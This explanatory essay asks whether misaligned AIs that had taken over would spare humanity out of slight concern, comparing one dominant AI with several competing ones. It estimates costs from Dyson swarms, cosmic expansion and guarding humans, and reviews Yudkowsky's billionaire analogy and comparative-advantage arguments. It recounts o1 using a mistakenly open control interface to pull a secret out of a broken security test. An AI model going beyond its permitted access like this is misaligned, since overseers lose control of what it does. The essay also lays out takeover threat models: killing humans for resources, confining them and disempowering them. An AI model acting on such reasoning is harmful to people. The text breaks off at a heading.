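# Whether slight AI concern for humans would spare them under one dominant AI but not among competing AIs

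## The claim and the background it needs

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether humans would survive a takeover by AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. One argument for survival is that Earth is a minute part of the matter and energy that such systems could eventually use. An AI could therefore keep humans alive with almost no loss to its other projects, and even a faint wish to do so might be enough. The argument works best for a single AI that holds all the power and has no need to hurry. If several AIs were competing for resources, any one of them that paused to protect humans might lose its place to the others, and a faint wish might be too weak to make it accept that risk.

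The argument depends on slight concern, a real but weak motive to keep humans alive that the AI acts on only when doing so means giving up very little. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), describes two possible sources of this motive. The AI might itself care a little about humans, or it might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for having kept them alive.

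### Why an indifferent AI would kill humans

The argument depends on slight concern because both its defenders and its best-known critics expect that an all-powerful AI would kill humans if it had no reason to spare them. The standard reasons come from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he assumes an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare and are easier to achieve with more resources. Such an AI would have a reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, because living things hold chemical energy and burning them would give it a quick boost. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

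Soares argues that an indifferent AI would consume Earth's plants and animals even though the rest of the solar system holds far more energy and the AI could mine asteroids instead. The AI does not have to choose between them. It will take any resource that yields more than the AI uses to collect it, and that includes the biosphere, however rich the asteroids are.

*On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI that wanted a great deal of energy would have good reason to surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of its light. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors in orbit. Soares expects Earth to freeze once the AI has built the sphere, even if the AI never takes an interest in Earth itself.

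Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the post that he thought people would die sooner and more mundanely, because rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so factories that kept multiplying on Earth's surface would eventually make it too hot for people to live on. Redwood Research lists similar possibilities: AI-run industry might boil the oceans, take the biosphere apart for material, dismantle the planet, or kill people because they were mildly in the way. Here, "industrial expansion" means all of this growth.

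Soares gives another reason, which has little to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) can build another, and the second could threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill humans than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. Christiano accepts the point for a weak AI still fighting for control but rejects it for a very powerful one, since such an AI could protect itself from humans using a negligible part of its resources.

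There are two reasons to doubt the starting point. First, an AI might be able to get everything it wants without taking anything that humans have. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, grants that humans would then lose nothing, but adds that an AI with insatiable goals would want their land, energy and materials too. Second, an AI might dislike rapid change or have no interest in growth. Redwood Research thinks this helps only a little. If several AIs hold some power and even a few of them want to expand fast, the expansion goes ahead unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it.

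Soares allows that an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around, as some people enjoy having horses around. Cars put most horses out of work, and the remaining horses are there because of those people. He doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI. The argument from slight concern starts from the same exception, and the question is how weak an AI's feeling for humans could be and still lead it to spare them.

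### One dominant AI or several competing ones

The reachable resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation expanding from Earth could ever get to. They are finite because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out later gets slightly fewer resources. A patient AI that kept humans alive would give up a fraction of what it could otherwise obtain, mainly because it would lose time building shelters or running its industry in a way that left Earth habitable. Christiano and Greenblatt both put this fraction at about a billionth or less.

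Whether an AI can accept that delay with little loss depends on whether it has rivals. A dominant AI is a single AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that holds effectively all power and has no serious rivals. Competing AIs have different aims, and each can gain resources at the others' expense. Many writers call a world with a dominant AI unipolar and a world with competing AIs multipolar. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, uses these terms.

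We can't reliably tell from the number of AIs whether they will compete. One reader of Soares's post objected that it implicitly assumed a single AI in charge of the world. Another answered that several AIs could agree to split the universe and the gains from dismantling the biosphere, and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. If the AIs kept such an agreement, none would have to hurry, and for humans they would amount to one dominant AI.

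Christiano's comment contains an early and clear version of the contrast. If AI society as a whole expands a couple of days sooner, it ends up with practically the same resources in the long run, but a single AI that moves a couple of days sooner than its rivals can end up with a much larger share of the total. Christiano was thinking mainly of conflict, in which an AI at war with its equals may need to develop fast, or seize resources from humans, to win. He called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, well above simple indifference.

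Soares replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought one AI could gain a decisive advantage and end any conflict quickly. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expected such an AI to make an improved imitation of humanity, which he did not count as letting people live. Christiano, by contrast, found a little genuine concern for humans quite plausible and feared that a war among AIs would keep them from acting on it.

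### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The price of sparing humans is tiny compared with the reachable resources.
2. The AI has slight concern for humans.
3. The concern is of a kind that human survival satisfies. The AI wants existing people to go on living, and would not rather replace them with something it likes better.
4. Under one dominant AI, nothing else outweighs the concern.
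5. Under competition, the price of sparing rises beyond what slight concern will pay, or AIs that have the concern lose ground to AIs that lack it, or the AIs fail to agree to leave humans alone.

The first four premises must all hold to support the hopeful conclusion that humans would survive under a dominant AI. The fourth assumes more than it seems to, because an AI may have killed a great many people while becoming dominant, for example by carrying out threats to make humans back down. Christiano also mentions AIs that want Earth in particular as a giant data centre, AIs too impatient to accept any delay, and AIs that do not like humans very much. Redwood Research adds that a slightly concerned AI might never get around to sparing humans, much as human organisations often neglect very small priorities that need few resources.

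The fifth premise leads to the pessimistic half, and its parts depend on one another. In Greenblatt's version, competition makes slight concern fail only if AIs in a massive industrial race cannot coordinate and sparing humans would also take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. If one AI could spare humans with few resources, the race would not matter much. If the AIs could make a binding agreement, they could share the burden or stop racing, so it would not matter much that an AI acting alone would need a lot of resources.

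The fifth premise matters little to people who reject the second or third. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. If he is right, humans die whether there is one dominant AI or many competing ones. The number of AIs matters mainly to people who think slight concern has a real chance of arising. Some of them conclude instead that humans are safer with many AIs, because there are more chances that at least one of them cares.

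### The debate from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 exchange that framed this debate, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He complained that Soares had not addressed tiny preferences for sparing humans at all, although they would decide the outcome because sparing humans would take so few of an AI's resources. Soares answered that he had meant only to explain what an utterly indifferent AI would do.

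In September 2024, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, responded to a cruder claim that was common among people who want AI development to go faster, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compared this to expecting a billionaire to hand a stranger a trivial sum. He disputed that size alone protects Earth. He agreed that an AI that wanted to preserve humans could easily spare the resources to do so, but he denied that anyone knows how to make an AI want that.

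Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with answers to readers' questions online. Two of the answers address slight concern for humans. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* treats the survival scenarios as niche cases and says the most likely outcome is that Earth is consumed for resources. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* grants that humans care a little about all sorts of odd things, but describes caring about humans in the right way as a narrow target. Greenblatt disagreed in notes from the same year. He guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, and found it implausible that everyone's death was overwhelmingly likely.

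By then, economic arguments about competition had entered the debate, and they reached different conclusions. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that competition would protect humans, because if they can flee from one superintelligence to another, the rivals have a reason to treat them less badly. He ranks a single superintelligence as second best for humans, because it would still have a stake in what they produce. His argument doesn't require a superintelligence to care about humans, but it does require humans to produce something a superintelligence wants. The argument from slight concern addresses the case where they no longer do.

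Two works from 2026 consider which kinds of AI would survive competition. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) imagines many equally intelligent agents, drawn at random from all possible designs, struggling for scarce resources, and expects the ruthless ones to win. It then points out that nobody is building that world, because the first superintelligence will most likely be a recognisable descendant of existing models. In November, Mohseni modelled the worry about selection formally. In the model, AI variants that leave resources to humans lose ground to variants that keep everything, unless someone reliably penalises keeping everything. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and much of the later disagreement about selection is about whether real AIs would grow that way.

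### Survival and control

An AI could let humans live without returning any power to them, and Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares agree that this loss of control would be bad even if humans survived. Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and he expects humans to stay disempowered and the long-run future to be much worse, even if nobody dies. Christiano says he cares a great deal about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not merely about whether people literally die. Soares goes further. He cares so much more about what happens to the reachable resources than about a small human remnant that he has spent little time thinking about whether the remnant would exist.

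One participant in the 2023 thread objected to the weight Soares gave to the larger loss. The participant argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, and that they will take literally a warning that everyone will die. A false warning would therefore mislead them, even if the speaker considered the alternative nearly as bad. Soares did not accept that he was misleading anyone. He suspected that people would want more than pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones if they thought about it longer.

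Separating the two questions also resolves some apparent contradictions. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that worlds with several superintelligences are probably safer than worlds with one, because humans are less likely to be disempowered in them. This claim about control could be true even if humans who had lost control were less likely to survive under competing AIs than under a dominant one. Mohseni uses a third standard, under which humans must end up better off than they were before AI. Survival in poverty or confinement would not meet it.

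Whether humans survive depends partly on how survival is defined. Redwood Research counts humanity as extinct if every human has died within 300 years of the takeover and as a result of it. People whom the AI scans and runs as software, known as uploads, count as alive if they consented or would be fine with it on reflection, and as dead otherwise. Soares says most of the people he meets doubt that an upload would still be them, and he sees no plausible future for humanity that avoids something he would call death. An AI that cares only slightly about humans might well choose the option that takes the fewest resources. That could be a brain scan or a shelter on a planet with boiling oceans, either of which would take fewer resources than leaving Earth as it is.

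## What sparing humanity would cost a single AI

How much an AI gives up to keep humans alive depends on whether it preserves Earth's environment, living people in shelters, or only uploads of their minds. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach, and that uploads might take about a trillionth. Shelters fall in between.

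Greenblatt offers these as rough guesses, but we can check them with simple physics. The AI's main losses from sparing humans would be the matter and energy it set aside for them and the delay, which would put some galaxies out of its reach. Much of the public argument has been about sunlight, which is part of that energy, but the AI would probably lose far more from the delay.

### Sunlight for Earth

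An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to let some light through if it wanted to keep Earth as it is. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of its own radius, R. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = ¼ × (R/d)²

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, given its radius of about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun of about 150 billion metres. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he compares it to $77 out of a billionaire's fortune. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

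That figure is for the gap Earth needs at one moment, but Earth circles the Sun once a year. A fixed arrangement that never shaded Earth would therefore have to let light through along a whole band around the Sun, as wide as Earth appears from there. At Earth's distance, the band is 2R wide and 2πd long. Dividing its area by the area of the sphere gives R/d, or about 4 parts in 100,000, some 94,000 times the momentary gap.

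The AI could avoid nearly all of that extra loss by steering or tilting only the collectors that were about to cross the line between the Sun and Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe a swarm of independent mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, as a first step in spreading to other galaxies. They expect each collector to have plenty of energy for small course corrections. The AI would have to keep making these adjustments for as long as Earth needed the light, because collectors that broke down or drifted would begin to shade it.

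Both calculations treat the Sun as a point. The real Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so collectors close to it would have to leave a wider gap to keep Earth's sunlight at full strength. Collectors further out could catch the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth.

Heat could be a bigger problem than shade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into useful work. If the other two thirds left the swarm as heat, evenly in all directions, Earth would receive its share of that heat on top of its ordinary sunlight and would become far too hot for people. The AI would have to leave a gap in the swarm and also point its radiators away from Earth.

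A gap would not help Earth if the AI takes the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that an advanced AI would do this, because the energy in a computer's mass ultimately limits how fast it can calculate and how much it can remember. On this view, the AI wants the Sun mainly as building material and secondarily as a source of power. To preserve Earth's environment, it would have to leave the Sun alone or light Earth artificially.

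In the long run, an AI that left even the whole Sun intact would give up only a tiny share of its resources. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the region a civilisation from Earth could ever affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. The Sun is therefore at most about two parts in 10²¹ of the material in those stars. The share given up would be much larger early on, when the Sun would be nearly all the matter within the AI's reach.

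The energy in Earth's plants and animals matters even less. If burning them yields about ten days' worth of Earth's sunlight, as Soares recalled, a finished swarm would collect that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

### Shelters and uploads

People need far less energy than a living planet does. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. As Yudkowsky points out, this is a fraction of the sunlight that already falls on Earth. It is about one 200,000th of that sunlight, or two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's total output.

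The 800 gigawatts cover only what people's bodies use. Growing their food would take more, because crops capture very little of the light that falls on them, and a sealed shelter would also need energy to recycle air and water. A more generous allowance is the power humanity uses today, which Ord puts at about 12 trillion watts, or three parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. Shelters that used a hundred times humanity's current power would still take less than a hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

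Uploads could take even less. Armstrong and Sandberg use 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate of the data needed to record the connections in one brain. They calculate that one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold this data for the population of Britain. At that density, about 130 grams would hold it for everyone alive, though a record of connections might not be enough to recreate a person. If uploads ran as efficiently as living brains, which use about 20 watts each, eight billion of them would need 160 gigawatts.

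These amounts of storage and power are too small to make up even the trillionth that Greenblatt allows for uploads. If his figure is about right, most of it must be for time the AI would spend on tasks such as scanning people before its industry made Earth unlivable.

### What a delay costs

The energy that humans need comes from one star. Ord estimates that all the starlight in the affectable universe totals about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 10²⁰ times the Sun's output. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about four parts in 10³⁰ of that total. Delaying the AI's expansion is different because it affects every direction at once.

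In the standard model of cosmology, a signal that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Space is expanding too fast for it to reach anything further off. Ord calculates that this limit moves inward by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost in a year is three times the fraction of the radius:

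3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

A year's delay loses one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies out of some 20 billion. A month's delay loses a twelfth as much, one part in 66 billion, or about a quarter of a galaxy.

| Delay before expansion starts | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 2 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion |
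| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| 5.5 years | 1 part in 1 billion |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 50 million years | about 1% |

Greenblatt thinks keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano similarly guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to advance as abruptly as MIRI does should expect a delay of hours or days. Under all these guesses, the loss would be well below a billionth, which corresponds to a delay of five and a half years. The trillionth that Greenblatt mentions for uploads corresponds to about two days.

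Real spacecraft would travel more slowly than light and reach less of the universe. According to Ord, this hardly changes the proportion lost to a delay, at least for speeds above 2% of the speed of light. The total within reach, however, depends heavily on speed. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and find that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million of them, compared with 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%.

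An AI that spent an extra year making its probes slightly faster could therefore gain much more than it lost. Ord argues that human civilisation would make up for a year's delay if the wait made its spacecraft faster, or success more likely, by one part in 5 billion. The same argument applies to an AI. An AI that had its own reasons to wait could protect humans in the meantime and lose almost nothing more.

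Stars also burn their fuel while the AI waits. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of its remaining light, about the same as the share of galaxies lost. Many smaller stars will last far longer and lose a smaller share. Ord also points out that starlight might be only a tiny fraction of the energy available to an advanced civilisation. Matter gives off far more energy falling towards a black hole than burning in a star.

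Ord warns that the cosmology behind these numbers isn't settled. They depend on dark energy, which speeds up the universe's expansion, having the same density everywhere and always. If the expansion stopped speeding up, there would be no fixed limit to the galaxies an AI could reach, and a short delay might matter even less. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, so an AI would have more reason to hurry.

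The numbers also depend on the AI caring about how much it gets and not when. To an impatient AI, a month's delay could be a far greater loss.

### A large share now, a tiny share later

The AI would have to protect humans long before it had a swarm around the Sun, let alone other galaxies. At first it would control only part of Earth, where people already use many of the valuable resources. Farms take up more than 40% of the habitable land. Even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, eight billion people would occupy some 6 million square kilometres, or about 4% of all land. Feeding, housing and supplying them could take a large share of what the AI then controlled.

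This is compatible with a price below a billionth, and a simple model of growth shows why. Suppose the AI's industry doubles in a time T when all its output goes into further growth. Suppose also that protecting humans takes a fixed amount of output, which at the start is a share s of the total. The amount stays the same while the industry grows, so its share keeps shrinking. Compared with an AI that spends nothing on humans, this one eventually runs late by

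T × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

If protecting humans takes half the AI's output at first, the AI ends up one doubling time behind; if it takes 90%, about 3.3 doubling times. With a doubling time of one year, even the longer delay loses the AI only six parts in ten billion of the galaxies it could have reached. The model breaks down if protection takes all the output, because the AI then has nothing left to grow with and the delay never ends. It would have to put its own growth first or give up on protecting everyone.

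The doubling time might be short. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines, which supply material for more collectors, which send power back to the mines. On fairly cautious assumptions, including five years to turn each batch of material into working collectors, the process uses up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass going in the last four. Power doubles about 55 times, or every seven months on average. An AI that delayed its expansion by one such doubling time to protect humans would lose about one part in ten billion of the reachable galaxies.

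Under their plan, an AI could also build a swarm without taking Earth apart or blocking much of its sunlight until the last few years. Once the swarm was complete, launching probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. This assumes that each probe delivers a 30-gram self-replicating machine. If the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would take between 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket. Spending a month or a year on humans would add little to a schedule that long.

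An AI that wanted to preserve Earth's environment would have to move its industry into space early, because the industry's waste heat would warm the planet. Machines on Earth's surface using 1% as much power as the planet receives from the Sun would add more than three watts of heat to every square metre, warming the planet almost as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That much power is about 140 times what humanity uses now, and a growing industry would reach it in seven doublings. An AI content to keep people in shelters could go on building on Earth well past that point. This difference probably accounts for much of what an AI would give up by preserving Earth rather than only sheltering people.

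Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano derives the one-month figure from a detailed model of AI industry, and it is among the least certain numbers in the argument. People often claim that Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft would follow within a few years of the automation of AI research. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, think people should look harder at what building a Dyson sphere involves. If industry grew slowly, protecting humans could delay the AI by years. With a doubling time of ten years, an AI that gave up half its early output would be delayed by a decade. It would then lose a little under two billionths of the reachable galaxies, which is more than Greenblatt's upper figure but still very little.

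### Guarding against a rival AI

Soares objected that surviving humans might build a second superintelligence, so the AI would also have to spend resources watching them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, replied that this would take few resources, because several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. He added that the guards could also look after the human habitat and run its machinery. The AI would not have to invent anything new, since its society would already be using the same secure computers and robots everywhere else.

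The numbers support Shulman even on much less generous assumptions. Suppose each person had ten guards and each guard used 10,000 watts, a hundred times as much as a human body. Guarding eight billion people would then take 800 trillion watts, or about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

Besides the energy that guards use, the AI has to consider the chance that humans could build a rival that takes everything from it. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad, on average, as the certain loss of a millionth of its resources, which is a thousand times Greenblatt's upper figure for preserving Earth. To keep its total expected loss from sparing humanity below a billionth, the AI would have to keep the risk from humans below one in a billion.

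Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could get the risk from humans well below that level by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But an AI that has only just taken over still shares a planet with the people who built it, and the danger from humans could easily be the biggest drawback of sparing them.

The period of greatest danger might be fairly short. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that because the universe is expanding, a group that leaves fast enough for a distant galaxy can get beyond the reach of anyone who sets out after it. Once the AI's probes had a big enough lead, a rival that started on Earth could no longer take everything. On their timetable for the swarm, that would take the AI a few decades. It could also reduce the risk by keeping people in shelters, where it would control all the equipment, or by storing them as uploads and not running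 them until later. A slightly concerned AI might therefore confine people closely for its own safety, even if it could easily spare the sunlight for a living Earth.

### The burden on the AI's thinking

Another objection is that concern for humans would use up computing power as well as energy. The AI would have to take humans into account in every plan it made, which might slow all its other work. This demand would never end, and it would grow if humanity did well and wanted more. On this view, even working out how much sunlight to leave for Earth could take more resources than the sunlight would provide to the AI.

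Most of the AI's computing would not affect humans, however. A machine in another galaxy, working on a problem unrelated to Earth, wouldn't have to check each step for its effect on people. Near Earth, the AI could settle most questions with a few fixed rules, such as a limit on heat or a region its machines must not enter. It would have to work these out once and then check only the plans that came near the limits. Even if it devoted all the Sun's power to human affairs forever, it would give up only about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight it could eventually reach.

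The objection has more force early on, when slower thinking could hold up the whole expansion. Suppose that taking humans into account made Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year project 1% slower. The AI would lose nearly four months, and with them about one part in 18 billion of the reachable galaxies. To lose a billionth, it would have to be slowed by more than a sixth for the entire project. Consulting humans about everything it built might slow the AI that much, but it could keep them alive without consulting them.

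## The billionaire who will not give you $77

An AI will accept even a tiny loss to spare humanity only if it wants humans to survive or gains something else from sparing them. Yudkowsky made this point in 2024 by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault won't send you that much, although he could easily afford it.

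Yudkowsky was answering people who claimed that the solar system's size alone would protect Earth and who rejected the idea that anyone could make an AI care about humans. He replied that an AI has no reason to give up even the little energy it would lose through a gap in its solar collectors unless it cares about something on Earth that needs sunlight.

He meant the comparison narrowly. He did not suggest that Arnault had never done any good, and he left whether an AI would care about humans to what he called a different and longer argument. Arnault could afford a $77 cookie, but so could people with far less money, so whether he buys one depends on whether he wants it.

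Sunlight is probably not the AI's main loss, but Yudkowsky's point still holds. A month's delay would lose the AI about the same share of the reachable galaxies as $2.60 is of Arnault's fortune, and an AI with no interest in humans wouldn't give up even that much.

### Whether the AI would miss the money

The comparison assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get, but it might stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's short answer is that a company that built such an easygoing AI would consider it a failure and build another.

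He also expects AIs that learn to solve hard problems to become persistent. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program and steal a secret, but the program wasn't running because of a fault in the test. o1 searched the network and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It used the interface to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret.

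In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky cited Stockfish, a chess program that tries to keep every pawn. Readers offered counterexamples from games, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. It often gives away points late in a game it is sure to win and finishes half a point ahead, because its developers trained it to win by any margin. An AI with a similar goal might leave Earth some sunlight because it had no use for more, but humans would be relying on luck. An AI that was merely indifferent to Earth's sunlight also wouldn't stop another AI from taking it.

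### Spending at random

Yudkowsky adds that even an AI that gave its resources away at random would be very unlikely to help humans. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion random purchases at $77 each, but there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could do with $77. In a shop with 10,000 products, a customer can fill a basket with four different items in about 400 trillion ways. If every basket cost $77 and Arnault bought 2.2 billion of them at random, he would have about a one in 190,000 chance of buying any particular one.

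This calculation treats every basket as equally likely. If he had a one in a billion chance of choosing a particular basket each time, he would have an 89% chance of buying it at least once. Similarly, an AI that spent this way could choose to help humans at least once even if they were an unlikely choice each time, provided they were much likelier than a typical item on an enormous list.

There are good reasons to think they would be. One reader pointed out that humans have a special place in the AI's history as its "biological bootloaders", the beings that got it started. Another noted that humans already exist, so the AI has to decide what happens to them, whereas it can ignore most possible causes. AI companies also train their models on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people and what they want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this training might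 give AIs about as much regard for humans as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't want to let the octopuses go extinct.

A critic in the same discussion thought this was special pleading. The critic imagined a future AI telling humans that they were one of its many predecessors, with no better claim than the generations of AIs that came after them, and that they had done little to preserve Neanderthals or chimpanzees. But even if the AI recognized nine million species as claimants and set aside as much sunlight as Earth receives for each, it would give up only about 0.4% of the Sun's output.

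In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares question whether training on human writing would help. They guess that AIs won't come to want things just because their training text mentions those things. They suspect that the human tendency to pick up wants this way is a quirk of our species, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. If they are right, the amount of training text about humans may matter little. The random-spending argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a rich AI to save humans by accident, but a weaker one to someone who thinks training makes concern for humans much more likely than other wants.

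### Billionaires who do give

Arnault was an awkward example because he does give money away. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay put Arnault's charitable giving at about $100 million, which is less than a thousandth of his fortune but 1.3 million times $77. Someone who expected a man so rich to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. According to another reader, an earlier version of the comparison used Bill Gates and acknowledged that Gates gives to charity, but for his own purposes and not to you in particular. Yudkowsky switched to Arnault because he expected Gates's philanthropy to distract people.

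Arnault also has a reason to refuse you that wouldn't apply to an AI deciding whether to spare humanity. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would take more than $600 billion, over three times what he has. The AI would have only one humanity to spare, and humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. One reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. That is a better comparison for an AI with slight concern for humans, but it doesn't apply to an AI with none.

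Christiano had made a similar comparison with humanity as a whole in his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and said most societies would spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

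Yudkowsky's share, 4.5 parts in ten billion, is much larger than a trillionth. If humanity spent that share of its yearly income, it would spend about $45,000 a year, roughly one person's salary in a rich country. Governments spend more than that on protecting a single endangered species. So people do fund things they want only weakly when doing so takes a tiny share of the total, although an AI might not have such wants.

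### No concern and slight concern

The two sides disagree largely because they are discussing different AIs. Suppose an AI would give up at most a share *v* of its resources to keep humans alive, and that doing so would take a share *c*. It spares them if *v* is greater than *c*. An AI with no concern for humans has a *v* of zero, so it lets them die however small *c* is. An AI that cares a great deal spares them even if it has only one star.

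The size of the universe matters only when the AI has some concern for humans but not much. More resources make *c* smaller, so a weaker concern is enough for the AI to spare them. Yudkowsky was right that more resources make no difference when *v* is zero, which is the case he was writing about. Christiano was writing about a *v* of perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, where more resources could decide whether humans live.

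In a podcast appearance, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that an AI would have to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But like Soares, he thinks that getting even this much is about as hard as solving the whole problem. He compares it to a computer that usually runs DOS, a simple operating system from the 1980s, but occasionally runs Windows 11. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11. Christiano disagrees because he thinks slight concern could arise without anyone planning it.

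A reader made the more practical objection that an AI with slight concern for humans may not care enough to save them. An AI might value your survival at a dollar. But if other machines are taking Earth apart, keeping you alive may mean moving you to a space habitat and supplying you with air and food, and the AI won't spend that much. Whether slight concern is enough depends on the resources needed to spare humans at the time. The figure of a billionth applies only to a patient AI that still has the whole reachable universe to use.

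### Selling the AI a cookie

Humans might not need an AI to care about them if they had something to sell it. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might enjoy the cookie enough to pay that much, but he won't if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

People who expect trade to protect humans often appeal to comparative advantage. This is the principle, associated with the economist David Ricardo, that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

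| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both, but its lead is bigger in buns. It makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's 45 hot dogs. Both countries get the same food for less work than they would without trade.

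There is also a limit to what Sylvanians can earn in this example. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, so it will never trade more than 2.25 buns for one. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour, so he can earn at most 2.25 buns an hour from trade. If Sylvanians need three buns for every hour they work, they will starve, even though trading is still the best use of their time.

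*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not whether the pay is enough to live on. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economist Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that most workers would probably still have useful tasks after great advances in automation. Even if they are right, those workers could earn too little to eat. *What about the horses* reports this objection from critics who accept that advanced AI won't make human labour worthless.

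Sylvanians could stop trading and go back to feeding themselves. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) argues that Ricardo's result depends on this option, because a country gains from trade compared with being left alone. Horses never had the option because their owners decided what happened to them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. Yudkowsky gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

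Humans could be in the same position with sunlight. Crops typically store about 1% of the light that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity. An AI that left a field to a farmer would give up about twenty times as much energy as the farmer got in food. The AI would gain from this only if the farmer's work were worth more to it than that energy, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

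### When an AI might still pay

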